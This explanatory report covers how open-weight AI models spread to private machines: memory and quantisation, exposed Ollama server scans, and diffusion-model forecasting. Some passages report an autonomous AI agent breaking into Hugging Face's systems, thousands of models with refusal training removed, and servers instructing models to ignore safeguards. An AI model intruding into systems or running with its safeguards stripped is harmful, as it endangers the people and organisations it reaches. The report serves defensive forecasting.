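To run at a useful speed, a model's parameters have to sit in a computer's fast memory. The space they take up is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often publish parameters at 16 bits each, which allows 65,536 different values. Quantisation rounds them to a coarser scale, and at 4 bits only 16 values remain.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
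|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1.5 TB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

The gaming card with the most memory, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB. It can hold the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 or 8 bits per parameter, but not the 70-billion-parameter model, even at 4 bits.

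The same formula can be used to estimate bits per parameter from a model's size. Kimi K3's published weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Moonshot had therefore already compressed them, and a user can't expect another fourfold saving. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its stated minimum of 217 GB works out to about 2.3 bits per parameter.

Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. CodeSOTA (2026), a site that compares hardware, describes the loss as small at 4 bits. The loss grows below that, though perhaps less than one would guess. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a survey of new releases, describes a 27-billion-parameter model called Bonsai that uses 1.125 bits per parameter. It fits in 3.9 GB, runs on a laptop at about 44 tokens a second and keeps roughly 90% of its 16-bit benchmark scores. The missing 10% could still include the capability a forecaster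 cares about, especially if the full model could only just manage it. Evaluators should therefore test the compressed version that people will run.

CodeSOTA estimates that fine-tuning a model takes three to four times as much memory as running it. A private user may therefore be able to run a model on a machine that could not fine-tune it, and would then depend on versions that other people have altered and shared.

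### Large models that do little work per token

Most of the big open models are mixtures of experts, in which a small routing component picks a few of the model's many blocks of parameters to process each token. *Local Models in Mid-2026* (2026), an enthusiast's account of running models at home, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. Qwen 3.6 comes in a dense version that uses all its 27 billion parameters for every token and another version that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion.

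All the blocks have to be available because the next token may need different ones, so memory use depends on the total number of parameters. Speed depends mostly on how many are active for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, a computer has to read 13.5 GB for each token with the dense Qwen model and only 1.5 GB with the mixture. A computer that reads 100 GB a second can therefore generate at most about 7 tokens a second with the dense model and 67 with the mixture. The mixture takes up more memory, at 17.5 GB compared with 13.5 GB.

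Mixtures of experts therefore suit computers with plenty of ordinary memory and no powerful graphics card. AI World lists a 1.5-billion-parameter model that runs on an 8 GB laptop, a 30-billion-parameter coding model that runs on a 64 GB laptop, and the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, which runs on a workstation that fits beside a desk. The very largest models are still too big for these machines. In *Local Models in Mid-2026*, an enthusiast reports not having enough memory to run Kimi K2.6 or the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.

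### Software for running models at home

People began running open models at home almost as soon as the weights were available. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and in March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program meant to run the model at 4 bits on a MacBook. In his notes, Gerganov described the program as "hacked in an evening". Willison (2026) recalls running the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on a laptop that month, in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*.

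GGUF, the file format llama.cpp uses, stores a model's weights, usually quantised, together with the settings and vocabulary needed to run them. So a user can download a version that fits their machine and start it without writing code. Ollama, a free program, downloads and starts a model with a single command.

The number of Hugging Face repositories that declare the GGUF format grew 464% in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire, compared with 16% for those using Transformers, the standard library for developers. Models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters now have GGUF versions, so the lack of a suitable file rarely delays local use for long. Popular conversions can get more downloads than the originals. The coding model Ornith had 1.14 million downloads in a month from its main page and 1.79 million from its GGUF page, though the second figure counts each GGUF file separately.

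### The wait for a consumer graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI published *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, which estimates how long private users wait for a model that fits on one gaming card. Its authors first worked out the largest model that would fit:

memory needed = weights + cache + overhead

One estimate of memory use assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter, slightly more than 4 bits. It adds 6.6 GiB for an 8,000-token cache, which holds the model's record of the text so far, and 2 GiB for other software. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) A model of 27 billion parameters needs 22.2 GiB on these assumptions, which just fits in the 22.4 GiB of an RTX 4090. The limit for an RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, is about 40 billion parameters.

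They then fitted two straight lines for each of four measures of ability, one to the best scores of models within these limits and one to the best scores of any model. For each measure, they calculated the average time gap between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
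| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

The first three measures agree partly because the index includes the other two. LM Arena is the only measure based on user preferences, and it shows by far the longest lag, which fits Epoch AI's warning that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. Twelve months is probably closer to the wait for a model that is as useful in practice. However, small models' LM Arena scores were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models, so that gap was closing.

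Individual lags varied more than the averages suggest. In Epoch AI's data, Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, was the first model within the RTX 4090's limit to beat Claude 3 Opus on GPQA-Diamond, 287 days after Opus came out. It was also the first to beat the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out only 175 days earlier. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on the same test that December, and eight months later the best model that fitted on an RTX 5090 had reached 74%.

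The limit of 40 billion parameters also holds only for short texts. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which raises the cache to about 15 GiB and lowers the RTX 5090's limit to roughly 25 billion parameters. Users can run larger models by moving part of the model into ordinary memory or compressing it further, if they accept slower or poorer output. Epoch AI expects that doing so would shorten the lag modestly.

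### Signs that the wait has grown

Epoch AI had not updated this estimate by the end of October 2026. The closest substitute is a September 2026 comparison by Mozilla, which gives the best score on the Artificial Analysis index at each level of hardware. The best open model of any size was 3 points behind the closed leader. The best that would run on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that would run on a single graphics processor was 23 points behind. Some data-centre graphics processors have several times the memory of a gaming card, so the gap may be wider for home users.

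Those points don't convert directly into months, but a forecast from the same year suggests a long wait. In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind GPT-5.2, so the total lag behind GPT-5.2 would be about two years, twice Epoch AI's longest figure.

A longer wait is plausible because the leading open models grew from DeepSeek V3's 671 billion parameters in late 2024 to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion in July 2026, while the most memory on a gaming card stayed at 32 GB. For Osman to be right, developers will have to do with 40 billion parameters what Z.ai needed 753 billion to do, a 19-fold reduction. One speaker's prediction is weak evidence, and the August 2025 estimate is too old to rely on. For a capability that appears in 2026, one to two years from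 the closed release seems more reasonable than six to twelve months.

### Renting instead of waiting

This second wait hardly affects anyone who can pay for a server. A machine with eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, which is more than enough for GLM-5.2 at 4 bits. A company, a well-funded criminal group or a government agency could start using such a model within days of its release. They could run a larger one, such as Kimi K3, by linking two machines.

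Hugging Face did something similar in 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, which refused. They finished the work with a quantised copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own infrastructure less than two months after the model's release, and an attacker with comparable equipment could have run it just as soon.

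A forecast that covers thousands of home users therefore has to include the wait until consumer hardware can run the model, but one that covers only a few well-funded groups does not.

### Finding servers from outside

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting lets it accept requests from anywhere on the internet, and by default it doesn't require a password. Some owners change it to reach their model from another device, often without realising that strangers can use the model too.

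Security researchers find these servers by sending requests to internet addresses and checking the replies. Each address has 65,535 numbered ports, which work like extensions on a telephone line, and Ollama uses port 11434 unless the owner changes it. A scanner that receives Ollama's typical reply can request a list of the installed models with their sizes and levels of quantisation.

The largest published study is *Silent Brothers*, which SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys released in January 2026. Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. China had a little over 30% of the hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026), followed by the United States, Germany and France.

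That total is far larger than the number running at any one time. SentinelLABS averaged 24,700 observations a day, so at most about 24,700 hosts were visible on a typical day. It saw 36% of the hosts only once, while a core of 23,000 hosts, or 13%, accounted for about three-quarters of all observations.

The servers mostly ran small and fairly old models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the most common families by every measure the researchers used. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, followed by smaller sizes, and 72% of the quantisations were at 4 bits. Nearly half of the hosts advertised models that could call other software, which matters for automated attacks, but models of this size were well behind the frontier.

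Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), an earlier snapshot, gives a better idea of how rare large models are. It recorded the size of every model running on the servers it found in September 2025. About 76% took up less than 5 GB, and only 0.23% took up 200 GB or more, as GLM-5.3 would. But Ollama isn't the usual choice for models that big. Their operators often use vLLM, which CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026) found much less often, probably because most vLLM servers sit behind other software that hides them. Scans of Ollama alone will therefore underestimate private use of frontier-level models, even among machines connected to the internet.

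An exposed server can also have many users besides its owner, so a person without suitable hardware may not need to buy any. SentinelLABS points out that an attacker can run spam or phishing campaigns on someone else's machine for free while the owner pays for the electricity.

### Why the counts disagree

Researchers scanning for Ollama have published totals from about a thousand to about 300,000.

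| Date | Source of the count | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cisco Talos, using the search engine Shodan | 1,139 |
| September 2025 | Censys, before removing suspected decoys | 21,100 |
| September 2025 | Censys, after removing them | 10,600 |
| April 2026 | insecurestack, using Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| May 2026 | CyberDesserts, using Shodan and Censys | 25,000–30,000 |
| May 2026 | Cyera | About 300,000 |

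The Shodan figures come from *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026), a security blog post that repeated Cisco's search and found 22 times as many servers. The post acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this could explain such a large increase. The Censys figures suggest that better recognition explains most of the increase, because Censys had already found at least nine times as many servers as Shodan in September 2025. Comparing the April figure with Censys's September totals instead gives growth of between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold over those seven months.

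NewMaxx (2026) reports an estimate from the security company Cyera that is ten times higher than the others from that month. The figure is more plausible as a total of all addresses seen over a year or more than as the number online at once.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, used the same method for a year, which makes their results easier to interpret. They checked port 11434 on 362 days between February 2025 and February 2026 and found 152,137 different addresses, but the daily average works out at about 13,300. About a quarter of the addresses (26.4%) appeared on only one day. They describe the exposure as growing. Their daily figure is somewhat low because they checked only one port, and Censys found more than a quarter of its servers on others.

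A broader count by Censys (2026) also rose, from about 183,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools in October 2025 to 294,000 in mid-2026. These tools include LiteLLM, which only passes requests on to models elsewhere, so the total isn't a count of machines running open models.

Daily and yearly totals differ partly because many home internet providers change their customers' IP addresses from time to time. A computer whose address changed every week would add 52 to a yearly total but only one to a daily count. Daily counts are therefore better for forecasts that use a threshold such as 10,000 private machines.

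Both figures are inflated by honeypots, fake servers that security researchers set up to watch how attackers behave. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four that imitated Ollama for 84 days and received 290,887 requests. Censys noticed that over half of its supposed Ollama servers were in one Amazon network. More than 70% of those offered 49 or more different services from one machine, which ordinary users have no reason to do. Removing every host with more than 45 services cut the total from 21,100 to 10,600.

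A real server may still be idle. Censys sent two simple questions to the models on those 10,600 servers, and only about 1,500 servers returned an answer to at least one. In a sample of 254 servers in the European Union, insecurestack found that 8 to 12% had a model loaded and in use at any given time.

### Estimating the servers that no scan found

Two incomplete scans can give an estimate of how many servers both of them missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. If the first scan finds n₁ servers, the second finds n₂, and m servers appear in both, the estimated total is

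N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one company finds 12,000 exposed servers and another finds 10,000 on the same day, with 6,000 on both lists. The second company found half of the servers that the first found. If it also found half of all exposed servers, the total is 20,000. Together they found 16,000, so neither found the other 4,000.

The calculation assumes that every server is equally likely to be found, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, and that being found by one scanner doesn't make a server more likely to be found by the other. Neither assumption holds for real scanners. If both companies check the usual port more thoroughly than the rest, servers on that port are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes m too large and the estimate too low. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes how researchers had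 this problem in 1998, when they used the overlap between search engines to estimate the size of the web. A later analysis that allowed for some pages being harder to find gave a figure about 2.5 times as large.

Address changes have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If the second scan ran a week later and 1,000 of the 6,000 shared servers had changed address by then, m would fall to 5,000 and the estimate would rise from 20,000 to 24,000, even though no new servers had appeared.

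Corrections of this kind don't cover machines that outsiders can't reach. If another 500,000 computers were running models behind home routers and company firewalls, neither scan could find them, so the three numbers and the estimate of 20,000 would stay the same.

Nobody has measured what fraction of owners expose their machines, so a count of exposed machines can't be reliably scaled up to a total. If one in 50 were exposed, 20,000 exposed servers would imply a million installations. If it were one in 500, they would imply ten million. Careful operators are also the least likely to be exposed, and they include the people defenders most want to count. Scans are more useful for following trends, such as how soon a new model appears on exposed machines, provided scanning methods stay the same.

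### Public copies without safeguards

Counts of altered models measure how many are available, not how much they are used. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose publishers had deliberately removed the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. They also found 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly in formats like GGUF that run on home computers.

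Once new software made the process easier in November 2025, publishers went from adding about 89 altered originals a month to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. They also adopted new base models quickly. Chinese models, mainly Qwen, rose from 1% of new uploads in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025.

Taking down an original does little to reduce this supply, because other accounts hold repackaged copies. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of them, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the count. Garcia and colleagues suggest that acting against a few such accounts would affect availability more than acting against the original publishers.

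These totals are rough. An AI model sorted the search results without any human check, and the count is of repositories, several of which can hold the same weights. It leaves out ModelScope and anything shared privately. Earlier researchers, using other methods and definitions, counted 8,608 and about 11,000 altered models. The label can also be misleading, because altered models in the study that counted 8,608 still declined about a quarter of unsafe requests.

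Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 projects that use these models on the code-sharing site GitHub, a quarter of them openly malicious. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in altered models, at about the time Ollama's library made those models easy to install, so ease of use seems to have mattered more than the number available. SentinelLABS found just 201 exposed servers with standard instructions telling a model to ignore its safeguards, but it could see only the instructions that servers revealed.

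The spread of a new capability depends less on the total number of altered copies than on which models they come from. A single altered copy of a model like GLM-5.3 could give frontier-level hacking ability to anyone with 217 GB of memory, whereas thousands more copies of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which make up 41% of the uploads, would not. A forecaster should record when the first such copy of a large model appears and when someone publishes a version small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

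## Mathematical models of adoption over time

Token counts, downloads and scans show how far an open model has already spread. To forecast when its use will pass a threshold such as 10,000 private machines, forecasters usually fit a curve to those records and extend it, using a type of curve from research on how new products sell.

The simplest curves are S-shaped. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. In the logistic curve,

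dF/dt = rF(1 − F)

growth depends on both the people who have adopted and the people who haven't, and r sets the speed. Growth is fastest when F reaches 50%, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first. The Gompertz curve,

dF/dt = cF ln(1/F)

grows fastest at about 37% and then has a long, slow tail. Neither curve can start from zero, because when F is zero growth is zero too.

### The Bass model

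Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, got round this problem by assuming that some people adopt without an example to follow. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) tested the idea on sales of eleven household goods. The equation is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The first bracket is the rate at which people who haven't yet adopted do so. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers influences from outside, such as advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, covers the influence of earlier adopters, which grows as F grows. Starting from F = 0, the solution is

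F(t) = (1 − e^−(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p) e^−(p+q)t)

Multiplying F by m, the saturation level, gives the number of adopters. If q is larger than p, new adoptions peak at

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

Typical values are about p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, close to the averages across 213 applications in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990). With these values, 3% of the remaining people adopt per year at the start, rising to 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22%, once half have adopted. New adoptions peak after 2.54 / 0.41 = 6.2 years, when 46% have adopted. By year 10, 81% have adopted.

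The forecast therefore depends on the choice of curve, even when everyone agrees on the date of the peak. If new adoptions peak when a model has 10,000 users, the logistic curve predicts 20,000 eventual users, this Bass curve about 22,000, and the Gompertz curve about 27,000.

Rearranging the solution gives the adoption lag directly. The time until a share f of the market has adopted is

t = ln[(1 + fq/p) / (1 − f)] / (p + q)

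With the same p and q, adoption reaches a threshold of 10,000 machines after 2.3 years in a market of 100,000, after 3.6 years in a market of 50,000, and never in a market of 8,000.

Open models spread much faster than household goods. If p and q had the same values per month instead of per year, the peak would come after 6.2 months. But Hugging Face found that engagement with an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release, which in the Bass model means q is no larger than p. Weekly downloads of GPT-OSS 120B doubled between its first week and its third month, which would require q to be larger than p.

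A large q doesn't prove that users copied each other. In *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010) describe a rival explanation in which people differ in what they can afford, and falling prices bring them in group by group. This can produce the same S-shape without imitation. It seems a good description of private use of large models, where people may be waiting for a version that fits their hardware. A forecaster who attributed the growth to imitation would then expect it to continue even after everyone who wanted an affordable version had one.

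The Bass curve also starts on the day of release. Muller and Peres (2022) point out in *Innovation Diffusion* that real products often go through a slow period before growth takes off, which the Bass model leaves out. For home use of a very large AI model, it makes more sense to start the curve when people can first run the model at home.

### Estimating the parameters before the peak

Bass estimated the parameters by ordinary regression. If S is the number of adopters so far, then

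new adoptions = pm + (q − p)S − (q/m)S²

This is a parabola, and its three coefficients determine p, q and m. The curve rises while adoption is speeding up, turns down after the peak and reaches zero when S equals m. Before the peak, all the data lie on the rising side, so the forecaster has to judge from a slight bend where the curve will come down.

Two invented products show how little early data can reveal about m.

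| Adopters after | m = 1 million, p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | m = 2 million, p = 0.015, q = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35,800 | 35,600 |
| 2 years | 85,100 | 84,600 |
| 3 years | 150,500 | 151,100 |
| 10 years | 813,000 | 1,213,000 |

For three years the two products' adoption totals differ by less than 1%, well below the error in any public count of open models. Yet one market is twice the size of the other and peaks after 8.6 years instead of 6.2. Low thresholds are much safer to forecast. Both products reach 300,000 adopters after about 4.6 years, but the one with the larger market reaches 900,000 after 8.3 years and the other after 11.8.

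Most researchers now prefer nonlinear least squares, which chooses the p, q and m whose curve best fits the observed totals. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits Srinivasan and Mason (1986), among others, with showing that this is more reliable than Bass's regression. Maximum likelihood, another common method, chooses the parameters that make the observed adoptions most probable. In its basic form it accounts only for chance in who adopts when, so with millions of adopters the calculated margin of error can be very small even if a price cut or a faulty count has distorted the data.

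Nonlinear least squares has its own bias. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (Van Den Bulte and Lilien, 1997), the estimated market size, m, tended to be close to the number of people who had adopted by the time the data ended. Across twelve innovations, a 10% rise in observed adoption went with a 5% rise in the estimate of m, a 15% rise in p and a 10% fall in q. The estimates drifted the same way in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so choosing the wrong model can't be the whole cause. In conditions typical of marketing, m and p could be estimated 20% too low and q 30% too high.

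For the product with a true market of one million, errors of that size would move the estimated peak only from 6.2 years to 5.8, but they would lower the estimated ceiling to 800,000. The forecaster would then wrongly conclude that use would never reach 900,000. For someone preparing defences, underestimating use is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on whether the adoption curve is skewed left or right, so forecasters can't correct for the drift by adding 20% to every estimate of m. A more flexible model doesn't reliably fix this either. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters in an analysis of six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

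Langrené and colleagues mention a more promising result for data from before the peak, obtained by combining least squares with a genetic algorithm, which tests many sets of parameters and recombines the best. This helps when an ordinary search settles on a poor answer, but it can't do much to distinguish between two very different markets that both fit the data to within 1%.

Outside information can help set the model's parameters. A technical note by DecisionPro, a marketing-software company, recommends fitting only p and q when m is known from another source. For private use, the number of graphics cards with enough memory gives an upper limit on m, though many of their owners will never run a language model. *New Models from Old* instead starts with the range of parameters found for past products and adjusts them as sales of the new one come in. Someone forecasting the use of a new Qwen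 model could do the same with earlier open models, provided the counting method had stayed the same.

### Models that replace each other

A single Bass curve works badly for a product with a successor. Downloads of MiniMax M2.1 slowed within two months, perhaps because users were moving to M2.5. A Bass curve fitted to M2.1 alone would imply that demand was ending, even if the number of people using MiniMax models was still growing.

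In *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations* (Norton and Bass, 1987), each new generation attracts its own users and also takes users from the one before. Shi and Chumnumpan, in *Modelling Market Dynamics of Multi-Brand and Multi-Generational Products*, give the equations for two generations, with the second released at time τ:

S₁(t) = F₁(t) m₁ [1 − F₂(t − τ)]

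S₂(t) = F₂(t − τ) [m₂ + F₁(t) m₁]

S₁ and S₂ are the numbers of units in use, and F₁ and F₂ are ordinary Bass curves. The second generation's own market, m₂, consists of people the first would never have attracted. The first equation subtracts F₁F₂m₁, the number of users the newer product has taken from the older one, and the second equation adds it.

Suppose an open model has a potential market of 100,000 users, and a better version released five months later adds another 50,000. Both models have p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per month.

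| Month | Older model | Newer model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33,000 | 0 | 33,000 |
| 9 | 57,000 | 29,000 | 86,000 |
| 12 | 41,000 | 77,000 | 118,000 |
| 15 | 18,000 | 120,000 | 138,000 |

The older model starts losing users after about nine months, although total use is still rising quickly. By month 15, the newer model has about 79,000 users from the older model's market and 41,000 from its own.

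Adding the two equations gives F₁m₁ + F₂m₂, because the terms for users who switched cancel out. If every successor keeps a capability, this total is all a forecaster needs to predict the capability's spread. The switching term is still necessary for estimating m₁, because without it the older model's market would look far too small.

The model suits AI for two further reasons. First, it assumes that sales are proportional to the number of adopters. Muller and Peres note that this is right for services and repeat purchases but wrong for one-time purchases, and tokens are much closer to a service. Second, Norton and Bass got their best results when they kept p and q the same for every generation and let only the market grow. If that holds for open models, a forecaster can take p and q from the previous open model and start forecasting the next one almost as soon as it comes out.

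Even for ordinary products, researchers dispute whether the Bass model's p and q (the strengths of independent and imitative adoption) stay constant from one generation to the next. Peres and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 household and electronic goods that found adoption speeding up by about 2% a year between 1946 and 1980. Later work on twelve product categories suggested a compromise, in which p and q stay constant but each generation takes off sooner because it arrives later in history. These generations were typically years apart, so they are weak evidence about AI models that appear every few months.

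The original Norton–Bass equations don't separate people who switch from the older product from those who skip it and go straight to the newer one. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* (Jiang and Jain, 2012) separates the two groups. This matters for download counts because someone who switches has downloaded two models and someone who skips has downloaded one.

Users of open models also move between developers, and sometimes back again, as some DeepSeek users did on OpenRouter. The Norton–Bass model doesn't allow users to return. Shi and Chumnumpan review models in which competing brands affect each other's growth, but the number of parameters rises quickly. A related model, which covered types of wireless service in Hong Kong rather than brands, needed 16 parameters for pagers, two generations of mobile phone and one type of cordless phone. Monthly data on a dozen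 rival open models, most less than a year old, would be too limited to estimate such a detailed model.

### A curve from scientific citations

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, took a different starting point. They noticed that open models, like scientific papers, tend to attract a burst of interest that later fades. They adapted an equation for citations to predict c, the number of fine-tuned versions that people have published t months after a base model's release:

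c(t) = e^(λΦ(x)) − 1, where x = (ln t − μ) / σ

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The equation for papers also has a constant for the typical number of references, set at 30. Fine-tuning has no equivalent, so Bhandari and colleagues set the constant to 1.

Differentiating the equation makes it easier to interpret:

dc/dt = λ(c + 1) × dΦ/dt

New fine-tunes appear faster when many already exist, as with imitation in the Bass model. The last factor describes attention, which rises after release and then declines. Growth stops here because people lose interest, whereas in the Bass model it stops because nobody is left to adopt. This seems more realistic for fine-tuning, since the same developer can adapt a model many times and the number of versions has no obvious limit.

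The three parameters are relative fitness (λ), immediacy (μ) and longevity (σ). Relative fitness is how attractive a model is compared with others. It sets the final total at e^λ − 1, so raising λ from 5 to 6 raises the total from 147 to 402. Immediacy determines how soon interest arrives, with a lower value meaning sooner. Longevity determines how long that interest lasts.

With λ = 6, μ = 1.5 and σ = 1, half of all the attention has passed after e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 months. Each fine-tune helps to attract more, so only 19 of the eventual 402 exist by then. There are 151 after a year and 304 after two. It therefore takes much longer than e^μ months for half of the fine-tunes to appear.

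Bhandari and colleagues fitted the curve to monthly counts from Hugging Face. They left out GPT-2 and versions of BERT because developers had released them long before their upload dates on the site. They identified fine-tunes by their tags and names, so they missed some that uploaders had labelled badly. Just 52 of the 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes, so the curve matters mostly for a small number of very popular models.

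As in the Bass model, early data are a problem because a high λ with slowly fading interest can look much like a lower λ with interest that fades soon. Some published fits gave implausibly large values. The curve also forecasts the number of published adaptations, not the number of users, which may range from none to a million for a single fine-tune.

### Assumptions that AI data break

Bass described goods that people buy once. Data on open models violate four assumptions that were reasonable for those goods: each adopter counts once, the market has a fixed size, the product doesn't change, and someone observes every adoption.

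Downloads and tokens count the same user many times. Multiplying the number of adopters by an average rate of use, as Norton and Bass did, corrects for this if the rate is steady, but for tokens it isn't. If longer agent tasks doubled the tokens per user with the same number of users, a curve fitted to tokens would show adoption doubling. Langrené and colleagues describe a later version of the Norton–Bass model that separates first purchases from repeat ones, and *Consumer Decision Making in a Multi Generational Choice Set* proposes a model that follows individual buyers through both upgrades and repeat purchases. Both approaches are easier to apply to a host's customer accounts than to public download counts.

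Users also leave, which the basic model ignores. A simple extension subtracts a fraction δ of current users in each period:

dS/dt = (p + qS/m)(m − S) − δS

Peres and colleagues cite an estimate that American companies lost about 20% of their customers a year in the 1990s. At that rate (δ = 0.2), with the usual p and q, the number of users levels off at 54% of m. Anyone fitting the basic model to this curve would mistake that 54% for the whole market. Customers on OpenRouter leave much faster than 20% a year.

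The market has grown quickly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that the number of model repositories on Hugging Face was doubling every 22 weeks up to October 2022, when there were 74,970. By summer 2026 there were 2.96 million. This 39-fold increase doesn't measure users directly, but there are probably many more of them too. The market can also grow suddenly when someone compresses a large model enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

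A Kalman filter lets m change over time. Each month it predicts new adoptions from the current values of p, q and m, compares the prediction with the actual count and corrects the values, correcting them less when the data are noisy. The Bass equation isn't linear, so the filter uses a straight-line approximation around the latest estimate. It can follow a growing market, but its estimates reflect a jump only after people have started adopting.

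A model's published weights don't change, but its price and the software for running it do. The Generalized Bass model multiplies the rate of adoption by a factor x(t):

(dF/dt) / (1 − F) = (p + qF) x(t)

If a price cut makes x equal to 2 for one month, adoption advances by two months' worth in that month and then continues at its normal pace. But x depends on the percentage change in price, and any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms, so this method fails for a model like MiMo-V2-Flash, which had a free version. When there is a free offer, it is simpler to fit free and paid use separately. A new set of weights is best treated as another generation in the Norton–Bass model.

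Most private use of open models is unobserved. Marketing researchers faced a similar problem with pirated software, because shops recorded sales but not copies. In *Software piracy*, Givon, Mahajan and Muller (1995) used a diffusion model to estimate the number of unseen users from monthly British shipments of computers, spreadsheets and word processors. In such models, pirates also persuade other people to adopt, so their influence shows up in legal sales. The results depend on the assumptions. The finding that piracy helped word processors to spread is reversed if random errors in legal sales and in copying are allowed to move in opposite directions.

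The method would be even weaker for open models. Hobbyists who recommend a model may leave a trace in hosted use, but an attacker who runs one in secret doesn't persuade others to adopt it. If scans always detected the same fraction of private machines, a forecaster could still estimate p, q and the date when growth peaks, because undercounting by a constant factor changes only m. But the forecaster couldn't work out that fraction from the data, and so couldn't predict when use would pass 10,000 machines.

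## How the adoption models perform on past records

A curve can match past records closely and still be useless for forecasting. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, fitted a Bass curve to seven years of American smartphone sales and missed by only 2.1% on average. That error measures only how well the curve fits sales that were already known. When they forecast the same years using average values of p and q from 23 older products, they missed by 59.5%.

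### How to run a fair backtest

A backtest repeats a forecast under the conditions a forecaster would have faced at the time.

1. Cut the record at some date and hide everything after it.
2. Fit the model to the data before that date, then write down a forecast and a range around it.
3. Compare both with the hidden data.
4. Move the date and repeat.

Several start dates are necessary because a method can do well from one of them by chance. The forecaster must also keep later information out of the first two steps. This information can leak in when the forecaster estimates the saturation level from the full record, borrows parameters from products launched later, or tests only products now known to have succeeded.

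The models' forecast errors mean little unless they are compared with those of a simple rule. One such rule assumes that growth stops on the day of the forecast, and another assumes that growth continues at its recent pace in a straight line. A model is more accurate than the straight-line rule if its average error divided by the rule's average error is below 1.

Percentage errors can be misleading when sales are low. If a product sells 100 units in its first year and the forecast was 300, the error is 200%, even if sales later reach a million. Goodwin and his co-authors avoided this problem by dividing each error by the product's average annual sales.

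A forecaster who gives 80% ranges should find that about 80% of outcomes fall inside them. But very wide ranges would nearly always contain the outcome, so the score also has to reward narrow ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, use the pinball loss. Suppose a forecaster gives a value v and a probability u that the outcome x will be below it. The loss is

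u(x − v) if x is at least v, and (1 − u)(v − x) if x is lower

If the forecaster is 90% sure that downloads will stay below 20 million (u = 90%), the loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when downloads reach 25 million and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 when they reach only 15 million. Averaging the loss over 99 values of u, from 1% to 99%, scores the whole forecast distribution.

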